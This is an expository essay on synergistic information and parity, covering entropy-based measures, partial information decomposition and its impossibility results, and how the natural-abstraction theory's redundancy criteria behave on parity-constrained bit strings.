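# Synergistic information, parity and the limits of redundancy-based abstraction

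## What the whole can tell that no part can

Synergistic information is available from several parts of a system taken together but not from any one of them alone. It poses a problem for one theory of concepts, which holds that the concepts different minds share summarize information an observer can find in each of many separate parts of the world.

The smallest example uses two coins. Someone flips both in secret and reports only that they landed the same way. Before the report, there were four equally likely outcomes: two heads, two tails, and the two mixed cases. Now only two heads and two tails remain, so the listener has learned something about the pair. But the listener has learned nothing about either coin on its own, since each is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

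Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, puts numbers on this. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The sum runs over the values x that the variable X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two fair coins have four outcomes, each with probability 1/4, so their entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After the report, two outcomes remain, each with probability 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit. The report reduced the uncertainty about the pair by 1 bit, but each coin considered by itself is still as uncertain as before.

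Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, write it in the standard form:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. When the two frequencies are equal, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

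Call the coins A and B, and let S be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each of the four combinations of A and S has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so I(A;S) = 0. By symmetry, I(B;S) = 0. But each of the four outcomes of the pair determines S, so it occurs with that value of S with probability 1/4. If the pair and S were independent, that probability would be 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information between the pair and S is 1 bit.

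Where in the pair does that bit sit? To answer this one needs conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|Z), which is the number of bits that X removes from the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. A rule of information theory, the chain rule, lets an observer take the coins one at a time:

I(A,B;S) = I(A;S) + I(B;S|A) = 0 + 1

An observer who looks at coin A first learns nothing about S, then learns the whole bit from coin B. Starting with B reverses the roles. Whichever coin comes second seems to supply all the information, so it can't sensibly be credited to either coin. Knowing S also makes each coin informative about the other. The flips are independent, so I(A;B) = 0, but I(A;B|S) = 1 because anyone who knows whether the coins match can work out one from the other.

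### From two bits to many

If we write heads as 1 and tails as 0, S is the parity of the two bits. The parity of a string of bits is 0 when the number of ones is even and 1 when it is odd. For two bits, parity is 1 exactly when they differ, which makes it the same function as exclusive or (XOR).

| First bit | Second bit | Parity (XOR) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
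| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the two rows where the first bit is 0, parity is 0 once and 1 once, and the same is true of the two rows where the first bit is 1. The second bit follows the same pattern, so each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, while both together give 1 bit. Griffith and Koch treat this as the canonical example of synergistic information. Nobody disputes the example, but they found no consensus on how to measure synergy in more complicated cases.

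The table's first three columns are also symmetric. Each is the parity of the other two, so nothing in their values distinguishes the third as the "output". Any two of these columns are independent, but the three together have an entropy of 2 bits, whereas three independent fair bits would have 3. A researcher who checked the variables only in pairs would conclude that they were unrelated.

The same holds for longer strings. If an observer has read all but one of n independent fair bits, the bits already read have some parity k. The parity of the whole string is k if the last bit is 0 and the opposite of k if it is 1. The last bit is fair and independent of the rest, so these two cases are equally likely whatever k is. The n−1 bits therefore give no information about the parity of the whole string, and neither does any smaller selection, since discarding data cannot add information. Of the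 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty selections from a 100-bit string, only the complete string gives any information about its parity.

In an earlier version of their paper, Griffith and Koch distinguish synergy, where the whole exceeds its single elements, from "holism", a stricter condition where a whole of n elements exceeds even its subsets of n−1. The parity of n fair bits is the most extreme case of holism, because the subsets of n−1 bits provide no information about the parity.

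This depends little on the bits being exactly fair. A small bias gives the parts some information about the parity, but that information shrinks very quickly as the number of missing bits grows. To see this, give each bit a score of +1 if it is 0 and −1 if it is 1, so that the product of the scores is +1 when parity is even and −1 when it is odd. For independent bits, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and a bit that is 1 with probability p has an average score of 1−2p. The combined parity of m unread bits therefore has an average score of (1−2p)ᵐ, where 0 would mean a perfect 50/50. Even with a fairly strong bias, such as p = 0.4, an observer who lacks one bit can guess the parity correctly only 60 per cent of the time, and for an observer who lacks ten, the average score is 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, which makes the guess almost no better than chance.

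A copied bit is the opposite case. Griffith and Koch give an example in which two inputs and a target always take the same value. Either input alone supplies 1 bit of information about the target, and both together still supply only 1. Information that can be recovered from each of several parts separately is called redundant. With n copies, any one copy is enough to know the answer, whereas any n−1 of n fair bits reveal nothing about their parity. In both cases the whole system determines a single bit, and the cases differ only in how the information about that bit is spread over the parts.

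### Why redundancy entered the theory of concepts

People who live in the same world mostly form the same concepts. They distinguish trees from dogs and speeds from temperatures, and a child can learn a new word from a few examples. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, offers a general explanation. It holds that small summaries of large systems exist, and that many different minds, human or artificial, converge on similar ones.

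In *Natural Abstractions*, a survey and critique of Wentworth's programme, Erik, Leon and Lawrence (2023) separate two claims that discussions of the programme tend to conflate. The first, which they call the universality hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Someone could accept this and still reject the second, the redundant information hypothesis, which is that those abstractions are mathematically functions of redundant or conserved information.

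The argument for convergence starts from the fact that no mind can track everything. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track the motion of each hair on the cat, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach the mouse, though the cat's position and direction of movement do reach it. As Erik and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, distant parts of the world influence one another in only a few predictable ways, so creatures with quite different aims still need to predict many of the same things.

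Wentworth himself takes the step from there to redundancy. The main example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) is a gear spinning in a gearbox. An observer can work out how fast the gear turns from any small patch of the metal, then use that speed to predict the motion of every other patch. The velocity of one particular atom is useless for either purpose. On this view, a good abstraction is something an observer can both learn and apply in many places.

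Wentworth also gives an example that shows why so little information is of this kind. A coin lands, and someone writes the result on a piece of paper. The coin's value is then thrown away and restored from the paper, then the paper's value is thrown away and restored from the coin, and so on. If the record is always accurate, the original result survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each round has roughly a 20 per cent chance of losing the result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it is left. In a world where influences pass from neighbour to neighbour and pick up noise at each step, only what is copied almost perfectly will turn up in many distant places.

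Temperature is the standard example. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a gas at thermal equilibrium and divide it into chunks that are a macroscopic distance apart, because adjacent chunks exchange molecules and so share other details. Every chunk has the same temperature, so an observer can measure it in any of them. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in another. Temperature therefore captures all the information the chunks share and nothing else, as Wentworth and Lorell's formal conditions require. A finite chunk determines the temperature only approximately, but the conditions allow small errors.

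The evidence for convergence is real but uneven. Wentworth and Lorell point to how easily people learn words, to the human-interpretable structure that researchers find inside neural networks, and to engineers' success in merging parts of separately trained networks. Erik and colleagues cite similar findings along with some contrary ones. For instance, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, and found that networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data still learned different representations. That task is a generalisation of XOR, and when every pair of inputs is equally likely, neither input alone carries any information about the result. So researchers have seen networks diverge on at least one purely synergistic task, although one family of toy problems is not much evidence for a general link between synergy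 and divergence.

The mathematics does not settle the matter either. Erik and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem yet implied any form of the universality hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell later proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, and one uses a summary of the temperature kind, then that summary is a function of whatever the other uses to account for the dependence between those parts. This guarantees that the first agent can translate from the second's model, but not that either agent will form such a summary.

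Erik and colleagues object that the definitions all depend on how one divides a system into variables. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of some point. The particles' positions share redundant information, since either one reveals the side, but their centre of mass and the distance between them share none. The two coins can also be redescribed, by recording the first coin and whether the second matches it. These two variables still describe the pair completely, but parity is now one of them. The puzzle about parity therefore always depends on a choice of parts, and to say that no part carries the parity is to assume that the parts are the coins. That choice is hardly controversial for coins, nor is it for chunks of gas or patches of metal in a gear, where distance in space supplies the division.

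The parity of a string is as definite a property as the temperature of a gas, and any two observers who read every bit will agree on it. But an observer who misses any one bit of a fair random string learns nothing about its parity from the rest. If shared concepts are redundant information, parity cannot be one. Either minds have no reason to converge on facts like this, or they do converge on some of them and redundancy is the wrong description of what they share.

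## Telling redundancy, ordinary correlation and synergy apart

Bits that are copies of one another and bits constrained to have even parity are both dependent, but in opposite ways. With three or more bits, checking pairs misses the parity constraint, so telling redundancy from synergy requires measures that cover all the variables together. Information theorists have proposed many such measures, but most of them fail on quite small examples.

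### Two ways to count dependence

Total correlation compares the uncertainty of the variables taken one by one with their uncertainty as a group:

T = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

This is the number of bits someone saves by describing the variables jointly instead of separately, and it is zero only when they are all independent. Dual total correlation starts from the group and takes away whatever belongs to one variable alone:

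D = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − H(X₁ | the rest) − … − H(Xₙ | the rest)

Here H(X₁ | the rest) is the uncertainty that remains about X₁ after observing every other variable. O-information is Ω = T − D. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

The two extreme cases show why. The first is n copies of one fair bit. Their individual entropies sum to n bits and their joint entropy is 1 bit, so T = n−1. Each copy determines the others, so no copy holds information that the others lack, and D equals the whole joint entropy, 1 bit. Therefore Ω = T − D = n−2.

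When n fair bits are under a parity constraint, each bit is still fair, so their individual entropies sum to n bits. The constraint rules out half of the 2ⁿ strings, which leaves a joint entropy of n−1 bits, so T = 1. Again, each bit has no remaining entropy once all the others are known, so D = n−1. Therefore Ω = T − D = 2−n.

| System | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
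|---|---|---|---|
| n independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n copies of one bit | n−1 | 1 | n−2 |
| n bits under a parity constraint | 1 | n−1 | 2−n |
| n/2 separate pairs of copied bits | n/2 | n/2 | 0 |

The copies and the parity constraint give the same numbers when n = 2, because two bits with even parity are copies of each other. The numbers differ for three or more bits.

The last row shows that O-information is unaffected by dependence that comes in isolated pairs. A value of zero can also come from cancellation. Entropies of independent systems add, so 100 copies of one bit (Ω = 98) and an independent set of 100 bits with even parity (Ω = −98) together have an O-information of zero, although the combined system has a lot of both redundancy and synergy. A negative value guarantees that some synergy is present, but synergy can also be present when the value is zero or positive.

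### Two systems with the same entropies

*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) shows with a pair of examples that no combination of entropies can do better. Each example has three variables, X, Y and Z, and each variable consists of two fair bits.

In the dyadic distribution, each pair of variables shares a different bit. If the shared bits are a, b and c, then X = (a, c), Y = (a, b) and Z = (b, c). In the triadic distribution, all three variables share one bit s, and their remaining bits form an XOR triple, so X = (p, s), Y = (q, s) and Z = (r, s), where r is the parity of p and q. Both distributions have eight equally likely states.

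| Quantity, in bits | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| H(X), H(Y) and H(Z), each | 2 | 2 |
| H(X,Y), H(X,Z) and H(Y,Z), each | 3 | 3 |
| H(X,Y,Z) | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual information of any two variables | 1 | 1 |
| Total correlation | 3 | 3 |
| Dual total correlation | 3 | 3 |
| O-information | 0 | 0 |
| Information common to all three | 0 | 1 |

The entropy of every subset is the same in both systems, so any measure that only adds and subtracts those entropies must also be the same. O-information, for example, is zero in both. In the dyadic system, each of the three isolated pairs contributes zero, whereas in the triadic system the common bit contributes +1 and the XOR triple contributes −1.

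The last row is the Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that X, Y and Z each determine exactly on their own. In the triadic system that variable is s. In the dyadic system, X and Y both determine a and have nothing else in common, but Z is independent of a, so the common information is zero. James and Crutchfield tabulated 21 measures, and only this one and two versions of the intrinsic mutual information, a quantity from cryptography, differed between the two systems. They also ran ten standard algorithms that infer networks of dependence from data. All ten returned three unconnected variables for both systems, because they assume that the dependencies form a network of one-way arrows without loops, which is true of neither system.

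James and Crutchfield imagine an experimenter with three probes, each touching two neurons and reporting which of them are active. In the dyadic case, the neurons form three synchronized pairs. In the triadic case, one neuron at each probe fires in step with one at each of the others, while the remaining three obey a parity rule. Only the triadic case contains a signal that can be read at any probe, but no calculation from entropies can tell the two cases apart.

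Common information certifies the strictest kind of redundancy, but it is very sensitive to small errors. If each of the three copies of s has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, every combination of values of X and Y can occur. Any quantity that can be determined from either one alone must then be constant, so the common information drops from 1 bit to 0. An observer could still guess s correctly from any one variable 99 times in 100. A criterion of redundancy for real systems therefore has to tolerate small errors.

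### Dependence that pairs cannot produce

A high-order interaction is a dependence among three or more variables that cannot be built from dependences between pairs. One way to detect it is to measure connected information, as James and Crutchfield do. This measure compares the uncertainty of the real distribution with that of the most random distribution that matches it on every pair of variables.

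In the dyadic system, the pairwise tables force the three equalities, so the most random distribution consistent with them is the real one, with 3 bits of entropy. In the triadic system, the tables force the common bit but not the parity rule, so p, q and r are independent in the most random distribution. That distribution has 1 + 3 = 4 bits of entropy, while the real one has 3. The 1-bit difference comes from the parity rule alone, even though the common bit also correlates every pair.

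Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, works with logarithms of probabilities instead of entropies. For three binary variables, fix the third at a value z and measure how strongly the first two are linked:

L(z) = log₂ [ p(1,1,z) p(0,0,z) / (p(0,1,z) p(1,0,z)) ]

A positive value means the two variables tend to agree, and a negative value means they tend to differ. The three-way interaction is L(1) − L(0), which is how much the third variable changes the link between the other two.

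If three bits have even parity 90 per cent of the time, and strings of the same parity are equally likely, the first two bits usually agree when the third is 0 and usually differ when it is 1. L(0) is log₂ 81, about 6.3, and L(1) is about −6.3, so the interaction is about −12.7, even though the first two bits are independent when the third is unknown. For three noisy copies of a hidden bit, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, L is about 3.0 whether the third copy is 0 or 1, so the interaction is exactly zero.

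These quantities are the same as the couplings in a generalised Ising model, a standard physics model of interacting binary units. Jansma reports that, together with a second, "dual" set, they distinguish the dyadic from the triadic distribution. They measure how much one variable alters a link between others, not an amount of information in bits. They become infinite when a combination of values never occurs, as under an exact parity constraint. For part of a larger system, the definition holds every other variable at 0, so the relevant observations soon become scarce as the system grows.

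### Dividing up what the sources know

The measures so far treat all variables alike, but often the question is what information several sources provide about a particular target. *Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) describes this as asking who knows what about the target. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, is an attempt to answer that question in bits.

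For two sources X and Y and a target T, the scheme has four amounts: redundant information R, synergistic information S, and the unique information U_X and U_Y that only X or only Y provides. They have to satisfy three equations:

I(X;T) = R + U_X

I(Y;T) = R + U_Y

I(X,Y;T) = R + U_X + U_Y + S

For XOR, each source alone gives 0 bits about the target. If no amount can be negative, R, U_X and U_Y must all be zero, and the third equation gives S = 1. In general the equations are not enough. As Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, point out, there are three of them and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves

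I(X,Y;T) − I(X;T) − I(Y;T) = S − R

Mutual information therefore determines the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the amount of either. Quax, Har-Shemesh and Sloot (2016), in *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables*, discuss the left-hand side as a measure of synergy called "whole minus sum" and warn that it can be negative when the sources are correlated. For three variables, this measure equals O-information with the sign reversed. With Z as the target, it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for both of James and Crutchfield's systems, although R and S are both 0 in the dyadic system and both 1 in the triadic system.

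Suppose X and Y are independent fair bits and T is the output of an AND gate, so T is 1 only when both are 1. Each source alone gives 0.311 bits about T, and both together give 0.811 bits. The synergy S therefore exceeds the redundancy R by 0.189 bits, but R could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. Fixing the values of R and S requires a further definition.

The gap between the number of unknown amounts and the number of equations widens with more sources. Two sources have 4 amounts and 3 equations, three have 18 and 7, and four have 166 and 15. Williams and Beer call each amount an "atom" and label it with the smallest groups of sources that are enough to recover it. For example, the label {1}{2,3} marks information that an observer could get from source 1 alone, or from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from 2 or 3 alone. The labels form a lattice, which is a partial ordering. Information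 that every source has by itself is at the bottom, and information that requires all the sources is at the top. The redundancy at any point in the lattice is the atom there plus all the atoms below it, so a rule for measuring redundancy yields every atom by subtraction.

### The quarrel over redundancy

Williams and Beer required that a measure of redundancy not depend on the order of the sources, that it equal the source's mutual information with the target when there is only one source, and that it never increase when a source is added. Many measures meet these conditions. The one they proposed, I_min, is the least information that any source gives about each value of the target, averaged over those values.

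The measure soon faced what became known as the two-bit-copy problem. Two people each flip a fair coin, and the target is the pair of results. Each coin gives exactly 1 bit about every possible result, so the minimum is always 1, and I_min assigns 1 bit to redundancy and 1 bit to synergy, although one would expect each coin to provide 1 bit of unique information. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, recount Harder and colleagues' objection that I_min treats equal amounts of information as the same information.

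In the dyadic distribution, Z consists of one bit from X and an unrelated bit from Y, as in the two-bit copy. James and Crutchfield note that I_min therefore gives the dyadic and triadic systems the same decomposition, while a later measure separates them correctly.

Harder and colleagues proposed an "identity property" as a fix. It requires that when the target is the pair of sources itself, their redundancy equals their mutual information, which is 0 for independent coins. Not everyone accepts it. Bertschinger and colleagues argue from game theory that independent agents can have knowledge in common about a joint outcome, and one later measure, which Matthias and colleagues write as I^sx, gives the two coins 0.415 bits of redundancy. Published measures put the redundancy of two independent coins at 1, 0.415 or 0 bits.

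The best-known measure with the identity property is called BROJA, after the initials of its five authors. Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, explain that it preserves the relation between each of X and Y and the target, but changes how X and Y go together so that they jointly provide as little information about the target as possible. The synergy is the information lost through this change, which for XOR is the whole bit.

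For the AND gate, one can rearrange the inputs so that they always match without changing either one's relation to the output. The second input then adds nothing, and the joint information falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits. Under BROJA, the 0.5-bit drop is synergy and the remaining 0.311 bits are redundancy. Under a stricter rule, only a quantity that each input determines on its own can be redundant. Independent inputs determine no such quantity, so this rule would give 0 bits of redundancy and 0.189 of synergy. These two results are the ends of the permitted range.

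Tian and Shamai give BROJA's synergy a practical meaning. If a transmitter sends signals to two receivers using a fixed pattern of signalling, the synergy is a lower bound on how much faster the transmitter could send information if the receivers pooled their signals. The bound is exact in the Gaussian case, a standard model of noisy channels. This is a good reason to trust BROJA's synergy value for two sources, but BROJA is not defined for more than two.

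### Why no measure has settled it

Some of the disagreement can't be resolved, because the properties people want contradict one another, and the contradictions come from XOR. Let sources 1 and 2 be independent fair bits, let source 3 be their parity, and let the target be all three together. The target has 2 bits of entropy, and each source supplies 1 bit about it. Any two sources are independent and together determine the whole target, so by the identity property they share no information about it. The three sources would then have to supply 3 separate bits about a target that has only 2.

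No decomposition for three or more sources can meet all three of these conditions: no atom is negative, two independent sources have no redundancy about their own pair of values, and relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the result. Rauh and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2014, and Matthias and colleagues show that it follows from these three assumptions, which are fewer than the original proof used.

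Their main theorem also covers two sources, but it replaces the identity property with a chain rule, under which the redundancy about two facts equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second given the first. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent fair bits, and let the target be S₁ together with the parity of S₁ and S₂.

- Start with S₁. Source 2 knows nothing about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once S₁ is known, source 1 has nothing more to say about the parity, so the redundancy is again 0. The total is 0.
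- Start with the parity. Neither source alone knows anything about it, so the redundancy is 0. But once the parity is known, either source is enough to determine S₁, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The total is 1.

Listing the same two facts in a different order changes the answer from 0 to 1. Of the three properties, non-negative atoms, the chain rule and independence from labelling, Matthias and colleagues think the last is the hardest to give up, and existing measures mostly lack one of the other two. BROJA keeps its atoms non-negative but violates the chain rule, while I^sx satisfies the chain rule but allows negative atoms.

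Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, go further and argue that the problem lies in the lattice itself. They take three separate XOR triples and give each of three sources one bit from every triple. The target consists of three bits, one from each triple and each held by a different source. Every target bit can be recovered from one source alone or from the other two together, so the atoms labelled {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2} each get 1 bit. A second system is the same except that the third target bit is the parity of the other two. Each target bit can still be recovered from the same sources, so the atoms don't change, but the sources now supply 2 bits about the target instead of 3. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no formula can recover the total from the atoms. An earlier paper from the same group, *Multivariate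 Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), contains a version of the theorem.

The result depends on how an atom is defined. Lyu and colleagues set each atom's size by the bits that fit its label, even when a rule ties those bits together. Matthias and colleagues instead define the atoms so that they add up to the mutual information, so two systems with the same atoms must have the same total. The theorem therefore allows consistent decompositions, but their atoms cannot always have the sizes their labels suggest.

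Several proposed fixes give up ordinary addition of information. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) attributes the problem to picturing information as overlapping circles. If sets A and B each have no overlap with C, their union has none either, but the inputs and output of XOR break this rule. Lyu and colleagues restore consistency for the special case where the target is the three sources themselves. They recognise that the three 1-bit atoms of an XOR triple are one collective contribution and subtract one of them from the sum, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. They offer no correction for the general case.

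Quax and colleagues abandon the decomposition and look directly for synergistic variables, such as parity, which carry information about the whole set of sources but none about any single one. Together, two such variables can still reveal a single source. Given three independent fair bits, the parity of all three is synergistic, and so is the parity of the last two, but anyone who knows both can work out the first bit. Quax and colleagues therefore separate synergistic variables into independent pieces before adding up their information.

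The measures agree on pure cases, provided that atoms cannot be negative and must add up to the mutual information. The parity of n fair bits belongs entirely to the atom that requires all n sources, because any other positive atom would mean that a smaller group had some information about the parity, and no smaller group does. A bit copied into n sources belongs entirely to the atom that all of them share. The measures disagree about mixtures such as the AND gate, and about targets that include a parity together with the bits that determine it.

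## What redundancy-based criteria do with a parity constraint

The conditions in the theory of natural abstraction are exact enough to work out by hand on a string of bits, so applying the theory to parity doesn't require a general measure of synergy. Some versions of the theory give the same answer for a copied bit but opposite answers for a parity constraint.

### The conditions as formulas

A latent is a variable that a model adds to explain or summarize the observed variables. Call the latent Λ and the observed parts X₁,…,Xₙ. Mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another for anyone who knows Λ:

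P(X₁,…,Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from this rule in bits, and their measure works out to the total correlation that remains among the parts once an observer has learned Λ. Strong redundancy requires every single part to determine the latent:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i

Weak redundancy requires only that the latent survive the loss of any one part:

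H(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) = 0 for every i

The approximate versions allow these entropies to be slightly above zero. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, where "redundancy" means strong redundancy unless otherwise stated. Strong and weak redundancy are the same condition when there are only two parts, but they can differ a lot when there are many. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives little information about it.

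The resampling criterion in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is older and needs no candidate latent. Every part starts with a value. At each step, one part is picked at random and its value is redrawn from the probabilities that the other parts imply. The criterion picks out the information about the starting values that survives many of these steps. The coin and its written record are the two-part case. Weak redundancy and resampling are closely related, as a footnote in *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) points out. If all the parts but one always determine a quantity, redrawing that one part can't change it.

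Strong redundancy limits how much information a latent can contain, while mediation requires a minimum amount. A June 2026 post, *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, matches each condition to an older quantity from information theory. A strongly redundant latent can contain no more than the Gács–Körner common information, the information in the largest variable that every part determines. An exact mediator must contain at least the Wyner common information, the least information about the parts that any exact mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only if the two amounts are equal.

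For most pairs of variables, the amount of information that can be extracted from both with certainty, the mutual information and the size of the smallest exact mediator are not equal. In the post's example of a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. Explaining the correlation therefore takes about 1.6 times as many bits as the correlation contains. For a parity constraint, this ratio has no upper limit.

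### Parity as a summary of independent bits

If the parts are n independent fair bits and the proposed latent Λ is their parity, then any n−1 of the bits leave Λ completely uncertain. So H(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) = 1 bit, and the parity fails even weak redundancy by the largest possible margin.

Parity also fails mediation as a latent, because the bits are independent until we condition on it. Once an observer learns that the parity is even, the bits' total correlation rises from 0 to 1 bit. A constant latent carries no information, yet it satisfies both mediation and redundancy exactly.

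The July 2026 post derives an identity that shows how these two failures are related. For any latent and any two parts,

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = [ I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) ] + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left side adds up the information each part gives about the latent once the other part is known. The bracket is the information the latent carries beyond what the parts share, and the last term is the dependence between the parts that remains once the latent is known. For two coins and their parity, the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the last term is also 1 bit, so the redundancy errors add up to 2 bits. The first bit is information the coins don't share, and the second is dependence between the coins that arises from conditioning on their parity.

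Resampling gives the same result. Redrawing one independent bit is a new coin toss, which makes the parity of the string random. Once every bit has been redrawn, no information about the original string remains. This seems right, since independent bits share no information, so a theory of shared information should have nothing to summarize.

### When the parity is always even

A parity constraint is a harder test because there is now dependence to explain. Let n be at least three, and let every n-bit string with an even number of ones be equally likely.

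Only a constant Λ satisfies strong redundancy. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, then some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂. But any two of the bits are independent, and independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. Allowing small errors doesn't help much. Suppose each bit leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Then X₁ and X₂ each supply at least H(Λ) − δ bits of information about Λ. Because they are independent, together they supply at least 2H(Λ) − 2δ bits. They can't supply more than H(Λ), so Λ has at most 2δ bits of entropy.

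An exact mediator, by contrast, must determine the whole string. Given the value of an exact mediator Λ, the bits are independent, so any value still possible for one bit can occur with any values still possible for the others. If some bit could still be either 0 or 1, flipping it in a possible string would give another possible string. But the new string would have odd parity, which the constraint forbids, so the value of Λ must fix every bit.

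Under a parity constraint on n bits, a latent needs n−1 bits to explain 1 bit of total correlation, whereas with n copies of a bit, a 1-bit latent explains n−1 bits of total correlation.

*Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) gives a general bound that leads to the same figure. If a distribution is a mixture of distributions whose parts are independent, its dual total correlation can't exceed the information in the mixture. An exact mediator splits the distribution into such a mixture, and the dual total correlation of a parity constraint is n−1.

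Could a much smaller latent do most of the work? Suppose that after learning Λ an observer gives the bits probabilities p₁,…,pₙ of being 1. Independent bits with those probabilities would have even parity with probability

½ [ 1 + (1−2p₁)(1−2p₂)…(1−2pₙ) ]

If the bits were independent given the latent, with bit i equal to 1 with probability pᵢ, their parity would be even with probability (1 + ∏(1 − 2pᵢ))/2. The actual parity is always even, so the remaining total correlation is at least log₂ of 1 divided by this probability. If 20 of the bits still have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the product is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, and at least 0.98 of the original bit of total correlation remains. A latent therefore has to determine nearly the whole string before it explains much of the correlation. A latent that reveals the whole string half the time and nothing otherwise halves the average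 error, but in each case it still explains either all of the correlation or none of it.

Weak redundancy allows the latent to be the whole string, the opposite extreme from strong redundancy. Any n−1 bits determine the missing one, so the string can still be recovered after losing any one bit. The string also mediates exactly between the bits, because once it is known, they have no uncertainty left to share. It is therefore an exact weak natural latent. Every exact mediator must determine the string, so no exact weak natural latent can contain less information.

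Resampling never changes the string. Whichever bit the procedure discards, the others allow only one value for it, so resampling restores that value. All n−1 bits of information therefore survive indefinitely. Each bit of the string is "stored" in the others together, as the coin's value was stored in the written record, but no single other bit stores it.

| System of n bits, n ≥ 3 | Largest strongly redundant latent | Smallest exact mediator | Largest weakly redundant latent | Information that survives resampling |
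|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits under a parity constraint | 0 | n−1 | n−1 | n−1 |

The criteria agree on independent bits and on copies, but for the parity constraint one version of redundancy returns a constant and the other returns the full string. Both are poor results if the aim is to find concepts, because the constant leaves out the system's only regularity and the full string is no shorter than the data. The regularity is easy to state, but it is a property of the distribution and is the same for every string. A latent that recorded the parity would always be zero, so the parity can't be what the theory is meant to find in this system.

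### How the parts are grouped

The result changes if the parts are larger than single bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into larger chunks, because their bounds on approximation error get worse as the number of parts grows. For the die, they would compare the first 500 rolls with the last 500.

When an even-parity string is cut into two halves, the left half has an even number of ones exactly when the right half does, so an observer can read this parity off either half. Once the parity is known, one half gives no further information about the other. The parity of a half is therefore an exact natural latent of 1 bit, satisfying both strong redundancy and mediation. It is also a real summary, since it discards nearly everything about a long string.

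This works only for two chunks. With three or more, the chunk parities form a shorter string that obeys its own parity constraint, and any two of them are independent, so strong redundancy is again empty. An exact mediator must now determine every chunk's parity, which takes m−1 bits for m chunks, but it need not specify how the 1s are arranged within each chunk. Resampling whole chunks likewise scrambles their contents but preserves their parities.

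So the same physical string has a natural latent of 1 bit when an observer divides it into two parts, but none when the observer divides it into three. A string of copies has the same natural latent either way. The theory already relied on a choice of parts, but for temperature or the speed of a gear, the number of parts hardly matters as long as they are large and far apart.

### When the rule is sometimes broken

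Real constraints have exceptions, so suppose the parity is odd with a small probability ε, and strings of the same parity remain equally likely. Any n−1 of the bits are still exactly independent, so strong redundancy still yields nothing.

Under weak redundancy, the whole string is now only an approximate latent. An observer who has lost one bit can guess it correctly with probability 1−ε. When the violation rate ε is 1 per cent, 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. The same error arises for each possible missing bit, so for a string of 100 bits the errors add up to about 8 bits, while the total correlation that the latent is supposed to explain is only 0.92 bits. Whether the string still counts as a weak natural latent depends on whether the criterion uses the largest error or the sum of the errors.

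By Austin's bound, an exact mediator needs at least 91 bits for this 100-bit string, only slightly below the minimum of 99 when there are no violations.

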